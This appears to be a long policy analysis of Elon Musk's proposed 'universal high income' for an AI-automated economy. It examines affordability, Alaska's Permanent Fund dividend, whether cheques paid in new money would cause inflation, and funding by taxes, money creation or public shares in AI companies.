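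The best reply to Santens is that a high income is unaffordable until output grows, because a payment of $50,000 a year would take more than half of today's GDP. In *Debatable*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Bourne (2026) calls Musk's idea a "bigger new entitlement we cannot currently afford". Bourne accepts that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring in some industries, but regards a future of mass unemployment and enormous national income as speculative.

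Santens concedes, "We can't do a high universal basic income right now", but he thinks the country could afford $15,000 a year for each adult and $5,000 for each child. A couple with two children and earnings of $50,000 would then have $90,000 before tax. The payment could rise as the economy grew. Santens cites a RAND Corporation study for an estimate that a tiny UBI, started in the 1970s and raised with productivity, would have reached $1,144 a month by 2020.

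So the cost of a high income is a reason to delay the high amount, but not to delay a smaller payment that could grow into it. Bourne would presumably still object to paying for a response to job losses that may never happen. Santens wants the payment even without job losses, because it would reduce poverty and insecurity among people who have jobs.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives another reason to settle the matter early. Rogelberg reports her worry that people who benefit from AI will ask afterwards why they should "pay for all these people's problems". She points out that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and who will lose. This uncertainty gives people a reason to agree to insurance now, and the winners will have less reason to agree once they know they have won.

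### A payment designed for people with jobs

Starting with an ordinary UBI has a drawback, though, because most proposals weren't designed for permanent technological unemployment. Someone who could never get another job would be stuck near or below the poverty line, on a payment meant to leave people with a reason to earn more.

The funding for a UBI may not last either. In 2016 Swiss voters rejected a basic income that its supporters had suggested setting at 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The Swiss government estimated the cost at about 208 billion francs a year, of which about 128 billion would have come from deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from people's earnings. If machines had then taken all the jobs, this money would have disappeared just as everyone came to depend on the payment. A UBI can permanently replace wages only if most of its funding comes from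 other sources.

### Depending on whoever pays

Permanence matters more to people without wages because they have nothing else to live on. A worker who earns $30,000 and receives a universal payment of $12,000 has $42,000 a year. If the government halves the payment, the worker's income falls by 14 per cent, and they might make up the difference with overtime. Someone without a job who lives on a payment of $42,000 would lose half of their income and have no obvious way to replace it. People whose labour nobody needs also could not strike, so they would have to rely mainly on their votes to protect the payment.

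Some people who replied to Musk's April post feared this dependence. The Washington Times reports that Justin Haskins, a conservative commentator, called the proposal "one of the worst ideas you've ever had" and warned that it would expand federal power over ordinary Americans. Richard Heart, an online influencer, suggested that the government might withhold payments for political reasons. *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion*, an article on the conservative news site The Blaze, predicts a nation of "passive recipients governed by the people who control the payments".

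Heart's fear is a better argument against cheques for displaced workers than against a universal payment. If the law entitles every resident to the same payment, officials have few excuses for refusing one to a political opponent. They would have more discretion over cheques for displaced workers, because they would have to decide whose job AI had taken. Van Parijs's case for a UBI also concerns power, since an unconditional income lets people refuse a bad employer. The Blaze doesn't mention that many people already depend on employers. But once employers no longer need workers, a UBI can't offer that kind of independence, and the government becomes the main source of income.

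An unconditional rule also wouldn't stop lawmakers from cutting the payment for everyone at once. Alaska has had that experience.

### Alaska's dividend

In the Economist interview, Beddoes asked Musk whether ordinary Americans might receive a share of his equity through something like Alaska's fund. He answered by describing how much tax he pays. The comparison is still useful because Alaska has sent a yearly payment to nearly all its residents since 1982.

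The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) explains how the state's dividend works. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals. The state invests this money and may spend only the returns. Under the dividend law, officials take 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the past five years, set aside half of the result and divide it among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $3 billion a year, for example, the five-year total would be $15 billion, and $1.575 billion would go to dividends. With 630,000 recipients, each would get $2,500.

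The state used this formula for more than three decades. Then in 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required a three-quarters majority. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the money to go to residents automatically, so the governor could not veto it. The court ruled that although the formula was still law, the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could reduce it.

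The table compares some of the dividends since then with larger amounts that residents might have received.

| Year | Dividend paid | Larger amount | Where the larger amount comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 | The legislature's budget before the veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | More than $2,300 | The dividend without that year's budget cut |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,900 | The governor's proposal |
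| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,800 | The formula in the law |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the formula unaffordable and now set the amount themselves, often near the end of budget negotiations.

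The amount of Alaska's dividend changed repeatedly during the 2026 negotiations. In February the House Finance Committee adopted a first draft of the budget with no dividend (KMXT, *The Alaska House’s draft budget has no PFD. Here’s what that means*, 2026). By April the House had approved $1,500 (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). In May the negotiators settled on $1,000 plus $200 to help with energy costs. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirmed the $1,200 total in September, ten days before the first payments.

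The lawmakers had a reasonable case for a smaller dividend. Following the formula would have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from the state's main savings account, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. War in Iran had raised oil prices and brought the state unexpected revenue, but the majority wanted to spend most of it on schools, infrastructure and other services. A $3,800 dividend would have cost about $2.4 billion if about 624,000 people received it, as in 2024, and the budget had a little over $8 billion of state money.

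Alaska's record is encouraging evidence that a permanent payment can last. Residents have received a dividend every year for 45 years, under governors and legislatures with very different priorities, and the February draft that removed it didn't become law. The amount has been much less dependable. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the dividend nearly tripled from $1,114 in 2021 to $3,284 in 2022, then fell by 60 per cent to $1,312 in 2023.

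Such changes are manageable when the dividend pays for new tyres or a winter holiday, though some Alaskans need it for groceries and heating. The same changes would be disastrous for people with no other income. In 2026 Alaskans received a little under a third of what the formula would have given them. A universal income of $50,000 cut in the same proportion would be about $15,800, below the official poverty line for one person.

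Alaska's experience offers less evidence about Heart's fear that a government would punish its opponents, since these cuts applied to every recipient. But some criminal convictions do disqualify people from the dividend. In September 2026, the Permanent Fund Dividend Division introduced a form for people whose convictions had been overturned, so that it could review dividends they had missed. A government that can exclude people convicted of crimes could also exclude other people, unless the courts or voters stopped it.

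A federal high income might be safer than Alaska's dividend because most voters would depend on it and fight hard to keep it. But it would also take up far more of the budget, so a government short of money would find it hard to avoid cutting it. Congress could make the payments automatic until a later Congress repealed them, or the country could guarantee them in the Constitution, which would be much harder to change. Alaska's founders avoided guarantees of this kind. They called dedicating revenue to a fixed purpose "a fiscal evil", largely because it took control over spending away from the legislature and the governor. In 1976, voters made an exception for the Permanent Fund's principal, which the state can't spend without another constitutional amendment, but the dividend has no such protection.

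## Would cheques paid in new money cause inflation?

Alaska pays its dividend from the returns on invested oil money, and under most UBI plans the government would pay people from taxes. In both cases the money already exists. When the government taxes Ben $6,000 and sends it to Ana, she has $6,000 more to spend and he has $6,000 less, so their combined spending money stays the same. Prices might still rise a little, since people with low incomes tend to spend more of each extra dollar.

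Musk has talked about creating the money instead. Ana would get her $6,000 and Ben would keep his, so prices would go up if the shops had no more to sell than before. Musk therefore has to address inflation, which advocates of a tax-funded UBI can mostly leave aside. He says the shops will have far more to sell.

### Musk's argument

In the April post Musk wrote only that output would outgrow the money supply, so the cheques would not cause inflation. The Miami Herald article quotes a stronger version, that the government "must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". On this argument the cheques are necessary because without them people would not have enough money to buy, at today's prices, what the machines make. "Disinflation" is probably a slip for deflation. Disinflation only means that prices rise more slowly, which most people would welcome with American prices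 up 3.7 per cent in a year.

Musk gave the fullest version of his argument to The Economist in July. When Zanny Minton Beddoes told him, "If you just issue checks, you're going to have inflation," he replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". He said that if output rose by 1,000 per cent, the government could create money "in the database" and prices would still fall, provided that money grew more slowly than output. He called this "just a statement of fact".

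The argument has three premises:

1. AI and robots will make output grow very fast.
2. The money supply will grow more slowly than output, even with the cheques.
3. The price level follows the ratio of money to output.

If all three are true, prices will fall, but only the third is close to a statement of fact. The second depends on how much money the government chooses to create, and Musk has never said how large the cheques would be. He told Nikhil Kamath in 2025 that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, according to Fortune. But nothing physical prevents it. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, said in a 2002 speech that the government can produce as many dollars as it wishes "at essentially no cost" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

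### The quantity equation

Economists usually write the third premise as the quantity equation:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar, P is the price level and Y is real output. If an island has $100 and people spend each dollar five times a year, total spending is $500 a year. If the island produces only bread, 250 loaves a year, a loaf costs $2. If a robot bakery raises output to 500 loaves and nothing else changes, a loaf costs $1.

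Suppose American output grows by 26 per cent in a year, the pace that would multiply it a hundredfold in 20 years, while the money supply grows by 10 per cent and velocity stays the same. Prices would then be 1.10 ÷ 1.26, or 0.873, of their old level, a fall of about 13 per cent. Musk describes this result, and the arithmetic is sound.

Musk's argument is close to monetarism, the view that inflation comes mainly from growth in the money supply. He has long admired its best-known advocate, Milton Friedman. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* quotes a post in which Musk called Friedman "the best" and repeated his remark that inflation "is made in Washington". Friedman's rule, as Fortune (2022) quotes it, is that inflation requires "a more rapid increase in the quantity of money than in output". Musk expects output to grow faster than the money supply,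 in which case, by Friedman's rule, cheques from the Treasury would not cause inflation.

Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, accepts something very like the third premise of Musk's argument but rejects the first, at least if it means nearly free abundance. He often cites Friedman's rule, and in April 2026, when other economists blamed rising prices on expensive oil, he argued that oil only appeared to be the cause (Fortune (2026)). TechSpot reports that he called AI "incredibly costly" because it needs so much water, power and physical capital, and argued that replacing everyone with it would cost firms more than employing people.

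Hanke's point about resources is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever cost nothing. His claim about labour costs is weaker, because it depends on what AI costs now. TechSpot contrasts it with the view of Nvidia's Jensen Huang that hardware and running costs will fall as efficiency improves. Musk's argument also doesn't require AI to be free. In the example above, prices fall because output grows 26 per cent, whatever the machines cost to run.

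Sanjeev Sanyal denies the first premise more bluntly. In the post Fox Business quotes, he says that output from AI and robots will not outgrow the money supply or demand by enough to prevent inflation. He gives no growth rate, so his forecast is as hard to test as Musk's. The milder claim that AI will hold prices down has wide support. Reason, which opposes the cheques, calls Musk "almost certainly right" about that, and any technology that raises productivity would be expected to have this effect. But according to Pringle (2025), economists who discuss the effect generally expect prices to rise more slowly rather than fall.

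### How large a cheque could new money pay for?

Suppose the government sends $3,000 a month to about 260 million adults, all of it in newly created money. Each adult would get $36,000 a year, a little less than the median adult's income, and the total would be about $9.4 trillion a year.

The most common measure of the American money supply is M2, which includes cash, current and savings accounts, small time deposits and retail money market funds. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* puts it at $23.5 trillion in October 2026. The cheques would therefore increase M2 by about 40 per cent in their first year. If velocity stayed the same, output would have to grow by 40 per cent to keep prices from rising. If output grew by 2.5 per cent, as the median economist expects, prices would rise by about 36 per cent.

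If velocity is constant, the money supply can grow as fast as output without raising prices. Dividing the new money among 260 million adults gives the largest cheque each could receive without causing inflation.

| Growth in output | New money in the first year | Monthly cheque per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.6 trillion | $190 |
| 10% | $2.4 trillion | $750 |
| 26% | $6.1 trillion | $1,960 |
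| 40% | $9.4 trillion | $3,020 |
| 100% | $23.5 trillion | $7,540 |

These amounts favour Musk's case because they are calculated as if all new money reached people as cheques. Banks also create money when they lend. M2 grew by 5.9 per cent in the year to October 2026 without any cheques, already more than 2.5 per cent growth in output would absorb. The Federal Reserve could restrain bank lending to make room for the cheques, but then people who wanted a mortgage or a business loan would bear some of the cost.

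In the earlier example, where prices fell by 13 per cent, the money supply grew by 10 per cent. That much new money would pay for cheques of about $750 a month, less than Andrew Yang proposed. So Musk could be right about inflation and the cheques could still fall short of a high income. Unless the cheques started small, output would have to grow by well over 40 per cent a year for new money to pay for a high income while prices fell.

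A fixed payment gets easier to support over time. The second year's $9.4 trillion would be only about 28 per cent of the money supply, because the first year's cheques would have enlarged it, and the percentage would keep shrinking. If output grew by Musk's figure of 1,000 per cent, it would be eleven times as large, and the money supply could grow by $235 trillion without raising prices overall. That is enough for 25 years of $3,000 cheques. To reach that level in 25 years, output would have to grow by about 10 per cent a year, which would be remarkable but far below 40 per cent.

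But the cheques would have to grow with the economy to stay high by the standards of the day. They would then keep adding about 40 per cent a year to the money supply, so the growth in output needed to prevent inflation would never fall.

### Cheques that arrive before the goods

The second premise will probably fail if large cheques start before the extra goods exist, and Musk has said that the goods aren't here yet. In a transcript on PolitiQuote, an online library of public remarks, he tells Kamath that AI has not raised output faster than the money supply, and points to federal deficits of around $2 trillion. (A deficit does not always create new money, because when a saver buys a government bond, existing money changes hands. M2 rose by only $1.3 trillion in the latest year.) He guessed, as Pringle also reports, that output would overtake money growth "in three years or less", which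 means by late 2028. He thought deflation might follow.

Suppose the $3,000 cheques start in January 2027. Output grows by 2.5 per cent a year for two years and by 26 per cent a year after that. The cheques are the only source of new money, and velocity doesn't change. By the end of 2028 prices are 71 per cent higher, and each cheque buys what about $1,755 buys today. Prices then fall every year, as Musk predicts, but they don't return to their starting level until the end of 2034. Someone who retired on cash savings in 2027 would face years of higher prices before the deflation helped.

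AI can also push prices up before it brings them down. Firms must first build data centres and power supplies, competing with everyone else for workers, materials and electricity. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) describes billions of dollars flowing into data centres and chips while productivity figures showed a more modest effect. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, the economist Paul Krugman similarly contrasts the already massive spending with its "still speculative" payoff. He recalls that in the technology boom of the 1990s, strong investment meant interest rates had to stay fairly high to keep the economy from overheating.

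Widerquist calls the no-inflation prediction "possible" but also "wishful thinking", and says the country can't rely on it to support a UBI year after year. He would use taxes to restrain spending when necessary.

Musk could answer most of this objection by tying the size of the cheques to the growth of output. The government would pay very little now and more each year as robots came into use. That would keep prices stable, but a worker who lost a job in 2027 might get only $190 a month, which would not solve the problem of unemployment. Alternatively, the government could use existing money at first and new money later, but then Musk's plan would need taxes or borrowing after all.

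### If people spend money faster or slower

A Mises Institute writer objects to the third premise. The writer accepts that more goods lower prices and more money raises them, but says Musk leaves out how much money people want to hold. Prices fall if people spend less in order to hold more cash, and rise if they try to hold less. In the quantity equation, this is a change in velocity.

With output up 26 per cent and money up 10 per cent, a fairly modest 15 per cent rise in velocity would cancel the fall in prices, and a 20 per cent rise would cause inflation of about 5 per cent.

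Musk's forecasts give people reasons to change how quickly they spend. He says money won't matter in 2036. Anyone who believed him would want to exchange their dollars for land, shares or a better house well before then, and prices would jump if enough people did. He also says prices will fall, which is a reason to hold on to dollars and buy later. And Rogelberg reports that he told Peter Diamandis that AI and robots will "run out of things to do for humans". People who had everything they wanted might leave much of their money unspent. The first forecast would raise velocity and the other two would lower it. The objection therefore shows that the ratio of money to goods can't settle the question by itself, but it doesn't show that the cheques would cause inflation, and it could even strengthen Musk's case for deflation.

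Constant velocity is a fair approximation in quiet periods. M2 grew by 5.9 per cent in the year to October 2026, and GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in the third quarter. The approximation works much less well in unusual periods. The Institute of Economic Affairs notes that M2 grew by 26 per cent in the year to February 2021, as the government spent heavily on pandemic relief and the Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent sixteen months later. If velocity and output had stayed the same, prices would have risen by 26 per cent within the year.

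Economists disagree about how much of that inflation came from money. The institute's writer blames money for nearly all of it, while central bankers also pointed to broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine. Either way, the episode is a warning about cheques that would add 40 per cent to the money supply in one year. It also suggests that a government might not notice its mistake for some time, since prices could take more than a year to show the full effect.

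### Average prices and particular prices

Peter Earle argues in The American Spectator that comparing total money with total output is misleading because prices are relative. AI might make software and factory goods very cheap without doing the same for energy, human attention or land. New money also reaches some people and industries before others, so some prices rise sooner than others.

Suppose factory goods and software fall in price by 40 per cent, while rent and personal care rise by 20 per cent. The cost of living then falls by 10 per cent for a household that divides its spending equally between the two groups, but rises by 8 per cent for a pensioner who spends 80 per cent on rent and care.

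Musk can reply that he was predicting the general price level, which can fall even while some prices rise. That fairly answers the charge that he is wrong about inflation. But the cheque may still not give the pensioner a high income, because that depends on the prices of the things they have to buy.

Earle also warns that sustained money creation can make borrowing too cheap, so that firms start projects that later fail. This warning applies better to money that enters through banks and bond markets than to cheques. A household that spends a $3,000 cheque on groceries doesn't directly lower anyone's borrowing costs, though the deposits may eventually make it easier for banks to lend.

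His most useful point is that issuing money "does not create income in any real sense" but "redistributes claims on output". Suppose output grows by 26 per cent and the government creates no new money. Prices fall by about 21 per cent, and $10,000 in savings buys what $12,600 buys today. If the government instead sends out enough new money to keep prices steady, the savings buy only what they buy now, and the extra goods go to the people who receive cheques. So even without inflation, the cheques would have a cost for everyone who held dollars, because they would otherwise have gained from falling prices.

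### Would deflation make debts harder to pay?

Falling prices can be dangerous for people with debts, because a loan is fixed in dollars and each dollar they repay buys more than the one they borrowed.

How dangerous falling prices are for borrowers depends on what happens to their incomes. In the main example, prices fall by 13 per cent, but total spending, and therefore total income in dollars, rises by 10 per cent because the money supply has grown and people spend it as quickly as before. Someone who owes $200,000 on a house and earns $50,000 a year has a debt of four years' income. If their pay rises in line with total income, to $55,000, the debt falls to about 3.6 years' income. If their pay falls in line with prices, to about $43,650, the debt rises to about 4.6 years' income. If they lose their job and live on cheques of $36,000 a year, it rises to more than 5.5 years' income.

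Deflation caused by abundance is thus much less harmful than deflation caused by people having too little to spend, provided the gains reach people in debt. But Musk expects most people to lose their wages, so many of the gains might go to the owners of the machines instead. This is the best argument for his stronger version. If robots replaced workers and nothing replaced their wages, spending could fall while output rose, and both would push prices down. Cheques would give money to people who needed to spend it and help them repay their debts.

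The federal government is the largest debtor. Musk has called AI and robots the only solution to its debt, which stood at $38.5 trillion in February 2026, and has predicted that deflation would take interest rates to zero and make the debt "a smaller problem". Fortune objects that deflation would make the burden heavier in real terms. Both can be true. After a 13 per cent fall in prices, $38.5 trillion would buy as much as about $44 trillion buys today, so the government would owe more in real terms. But the economy would also produce 26 per cent more goods and dollar incomes would rise by 10 per cent, so the same debt would be a smaller share of GDP. If dollar incomes didn't rise, that share wouldn't shrink, even if output grew.

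Zero interest rates would also help less than Musk suggests. The government pays about $1 trillion a year in interest, and it would have to keep paying the agreed rate on existing fixed-rate bonds until they matured. Falling prices would make new loans expensive even at a zero rate. If someone borrows $1,000 for a year at no interest while prices fall by 13 per cent, the $1,000 they repay buys about 15 per cent more than the $1,000 they received. A carmaker or builder whose own prices were falling might therefore decide not to borrow.

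### How the Federal Reserve would respond

The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 per cent a year, so it would treat a 13 per cent fall in prices as a serious failure. It would normally begin by cutting interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending. Once rates were near zero, it could create money to buy bonds. In the same 2002 speech, Bernanke said a government can lower the value of a dollar by putting more dollars into circulation, "or even by credibly threatening to do so".

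This makes Musk's forecast of deflation doubtful even if he is right about the robots, because the Federal Reserve would try to make the money supply grow somewhat faster than output. With output up 26 per cent and velocity constant, 2 per cent inflation would require the money supply to grow by about 28.5 per cent, or $6.7 trillion. Sending that money directly to households is a coherent way to raise spending, and it might work better than buying bonds if most people had no wages and banks had few borrowers. So the stronger version of Musk's argument contains a sensible policy for an economy in which output is growing much faster than demand.

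If the cheques came too early, the Federal Reserve would have to raise interest rates to discourage other spending. Homebuyers and small firms would then pay for part of the universal income through more expensive loans, and the Fed could end up offsetting the effect of the money Congress sent out.

Cheques limited to what keeps prices stable would also be an unreliable income, because their size would depend on economic growth. At 26 per cent growth, the $6.7 trillion would give each adult about $25,800 a year. If growth dropped to 2.5 per cent, the government could give each adult only about $4,100 in new money and still meet a 2 per cent inflation target. Someone living on the cheque alone would lose 84 per cent of their income.

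## Who would pay: taxes, new money or shares in AI companies

A cheque is a claim on goods and services, and in the economy Musk expects, machines make nearly all of them. If people without wages are to have a high income, the machines' owners must get less of the output than they otherwise would. A government can do this with taxes, new money or shared ownership, but the choice affects who bears the cost and who controls the machines.

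### Three people and one set of robots

In a tiny economy, Olga owns all the robots. They make 90 baskets of goods a year, which sell for $1,000 each. Paul and Quinn have no jobs. Olga has all the money, $90,000, and once a year everyone spends all they have. If the government does nothing, Olga gets all 90 baskets.

Suppose the government takes 60 per cent of Olga's income in tax and divides the $54,000 equally among all three people. Paul and Quinn can each buy 18 baskets. Olga keeps $36,000, gets $18,000 back and can buy 54 baskets.

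The government could instead create $135,000 and send each person $45,000. Total spending rises to $225,000, but there are still only 90 baskets, so the price of a basket rises to $2,500. Paul and Quinn again get 18 baskets each and Olga gets 54. She pays no tax, but because of the higher price she can buy 36 fewer baskets, the same reduction as under the tax.

The government could instead move 60 per cent of Olga's robots into a public fund that pays all three people the same dividend. Olga would get 36 baskets from her remaining robots and 18 from the fund. Paul and Quinn would get 18 each, as before.

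Musk would say that the robots will soon make far more than 90 baskets. If they make 225, the $135,000 of new money doesn't raise the price, but Olga still gets 90 fewer baskets than she would have without the cheques.

The three methods differ more in later years. With new money, Olga, who sold the baskets, has the money back at the end of the first year, so the same cheques buy Paul and Quinn less the next year unless output keeps growing. With a tax, the money is collected again every year. The fund pays more whenever the robots earn more, and whoever runs it can have a say in what the robots do.

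These methods also take from different people in a real economy, where savings and machines often have different owners. New money takes from people who hold dollars, so someone like Musk, whose wealth is mostly in company shares, would lose much less from it than from a tax on capital or a transfer of shares.

### What Musk has said about funding

Two months after his April post, Musk filled in part of what it had left out. He wrote that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, which dates the post to 21 June 2026. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. President Trump had also told reporters that month that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax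 on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). From the word "directly", Musk seems to prefer cheques to public shareholdings, although the quoted words don't mention shareholdings.

In July, The Economist reported that Musk was fine with paying "trillions in tax". But he didn't propose a tax on AI companies or connect the money to the cheques, and he expected taxation to matter less and less. At $50,000 a year for every American, a trillion dollars would last about three weeks.

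The findings in Sanders's bill list Musk, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and cite his April post as evidence. But in that post Musk asked for federal cheques and didn't mention a fund. He and Sanders agree that the public should receive money, though they seem to disagree about whether it should also own such a fund.

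### Half of every large AI company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A firm with 100 shares would give the government 100 new ones, so someone who had owned 10 per cent of the firm would then own 5 per cent. If the firm issued more shares later, it would have to match them with shares for the government.

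The company would pay the tax in stock instead of cash, so the tax would work even if the company made no profit. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quotes Sanders describing it as a tax on something "far more valuable" than profits, namely the stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, and the tax would apply only to those operations.

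The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Distributing 5 per cent a year would pay out $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. That is about $86 a month, less than the $100 Santens gave as an example of a UBI that is far too low.

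The table shows how large the fund would have to be to support higher payments from the same 5 per cent, at today's prices and population.

| Yearly payment per person | Fund required | Multiple of $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,030 | $7 trillion | 1 |
| $12,000 | $82 trillion | 12 |
| $16,330 (the poverty line) | $111 trillion | 16 |
| $50,000 | $340 trillion | 49 |

A fund of $340 trillion would be worth about 11 times annual GDP, and the companies would have to grow until they were worth twice that, because the fund would own only half of them. Sanders's office says the fund could one day give everyone a decent standard of living if the companies keep growing as fast as many analysts expect.

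Even the first $1,030 is uncertain. The bill bars distributions that would require selling shares, and Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell them. The money would have to come from company dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. If dividends came to 1 per cent of the shares' value instead of 5, each person would get about $206 a year.

Congress would also have to approve the spending, and could fund health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's dividend shows how much can depend on such a vote. Sanders's office adds that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. This is only partly right, because although the public would have paid nothing for its shares, its dividends could shrink along with other shareholders'.

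As of August, the bill had one sponsor and had seen no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

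Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed sharing ownership through an American Equity Fund, which would tax land and the value of companies and pay each person a projected $13,500 a year after ten years. Liu's *Beyond Redistribution*, a post on the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, calls that "hardly an amount of great abundance". That amount is more than Andrew Yang proposed but still below the poverty line. OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Altman has suggested giving people a share of computing power. People would still need to sell the use of that share to cover expenses such as rent.

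### Asking the rich to pay more

Widerquist thinks Musk's main omission is tax. He agrees with Musk that the government should send cheques, but wants the richest 1, 10 or 20 per cent of Americans to accept higher taxes in return. He thinks the top 1 per cent can afford them because they have received most of the gains from half a century of growth.

The average bill depends heavily on which of Widerquist's three groups pays. The poverty-ending UBI that he and Rossbach priced has a net cost of $783.7 billion a year. If only the richest 1 per cent of American adults paid for it, the average bill would be about $300,000. It would be about $30,000 if the top 10 per cent paid, and about $15,000 if the top 20 per cent did. Someone who only just belonged to the top fifth would presumably pay much less than the average. These sums are large but imaginable, unlike the cost of a $50,000 payment at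 today's level of output.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more specific than Musk about where the money might come from. In an essay that Roll Call quotes, he writes that a UBI "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax", which people pay when they sell shares or other assets at a profit. He also mentions giving everyone a capital account.

Governments might not collect such taxes, which is why Vinod Khosla says money will stop mattering only if politics permits the abundance. Khosla favours a UBI but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one. Lichtenberg quotes him as writing that the outcome depends on elected officials' "willingness to tackle the severe redistribution problem pure capitalism may create".

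### Why income would move to the owners of hardware

Most taxes on individuals now fall on wages, and Musk expects wages to disappear. A government that wanted to fund a high income would have to tax whatever replaced them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main candidates in one theoretical framework. It defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

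Their basic equation for output is:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output and K is physical capital, which includes robots and "compute", the computers that run AI. H is human mental work and AI is the work of AI software. G combines the two kinds of thinking into a single input, and F combines that input with physical capital. Growiec and colleagues assume that a large increase in either thinking or physical capital adds little output without an increase in the other.

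Once software can replace human thinking in every task, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and customers pay mainly for that. In a warehouse with ten robots, for example, an eleventh robot would move more boxes, but another copy of the software that controls them, which costs almost nothing, would not. In the model, the share of income that goes to physical capital rises towards 100 per cent, while the shares of human labour and AI software fall towards zero. The software companies' share may rise sharply for a while first.

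This would widen inequality because capital is distributed far less equally than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

A cheque alone doesn't narrow the dollar gap between people, since everyone gets the same amount. The tax that pays for it does. If all income comes from domestically owned capital and the government divides the tax revenue equally, the model's long-run result simplifies to:

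inequality after tax = (1 − t)² × inequality before tax

Here t is the tax rate on capital income, and inequality means the variance of incomes relative to the average. In the three-person economy, the 60 per cent tax cuts Olga's lead over Paul and Quinn from 90 baskets to 36. The new gap is 40 per cent of the old one, so the variance falls to 16 per cent of its old value.

Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital ownership, can produce the same incomes. Growiec and colleagues conclude that these two policies are the most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality, because both reach the income from hardware. They think basic capital might also be harder to evade, though they call this speculative. Basic capital works only if people can't sell or accumulate their shares. Otherwise Paul might sell his to Olga in a bad year, and the economy would gradually return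 to where it began.

The other taxes in the survey do less, at least in the long run. A consumption tax could be useful while wages are falling, but it falls on everyone's spending instead of on the owners of hardware. A land tax has the advantage that nobody can move land abroad, but land and other natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income. A "token tax" would charge AI companies for each token, the small unit of text they use to measure and bill for their models' work. It could reduce inequality a good deal at first, but if Growiec and colleagues are right, it would raise less and less relative to the economy as software became abundant.

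*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several politicians and executives who want a tax on tokens. It also cites a critic who objects that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a token, so they could reduce the count without changing what they do.

### Why the payment has to grow

Both policies that Growiec and colleagues favour depend on the payment keeping up with capital income. Under basic capital, this happens automatically. If Olga's robots double their output to 180 baskets and prices stay the same, the public fund pays each person 36 baskets' worth instead of 18.

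A cash payment grows only if the law requires it to. If the law sets it at $18,000, Paul and Quinn still get 18 baskets each, and the government can cut Olga's tax from 60 to 30 per cent. Their share of output falls from a fifth each to a tenth, though nobody has voted to reduce the payment. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. If the economy grew as fast as Musk expects, the rule for increasing the payment would matter more than the starting amount.

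The same shift that takes away wages could make a high income affordable. Suppose capital owners receive 40 per cent of today's GDP, or about $36,000 per head. Even taxing all of that would not pay everyone $50,000. If GDP per head rose to $200,000 and capital owners received 90 per cent of it, a tax of about 28 per cent on their income would be enough.

These results hold only if AI can do all essential work. If people remain necessary for some of it, then in the model, pay for those tasks rises and inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level. Growiec and colleagues predict the direction of these changes but not their size, and they don't model how strongly higher taxes would discourage investment. They also warn that owners could move capital abroad unless countries cooperated.

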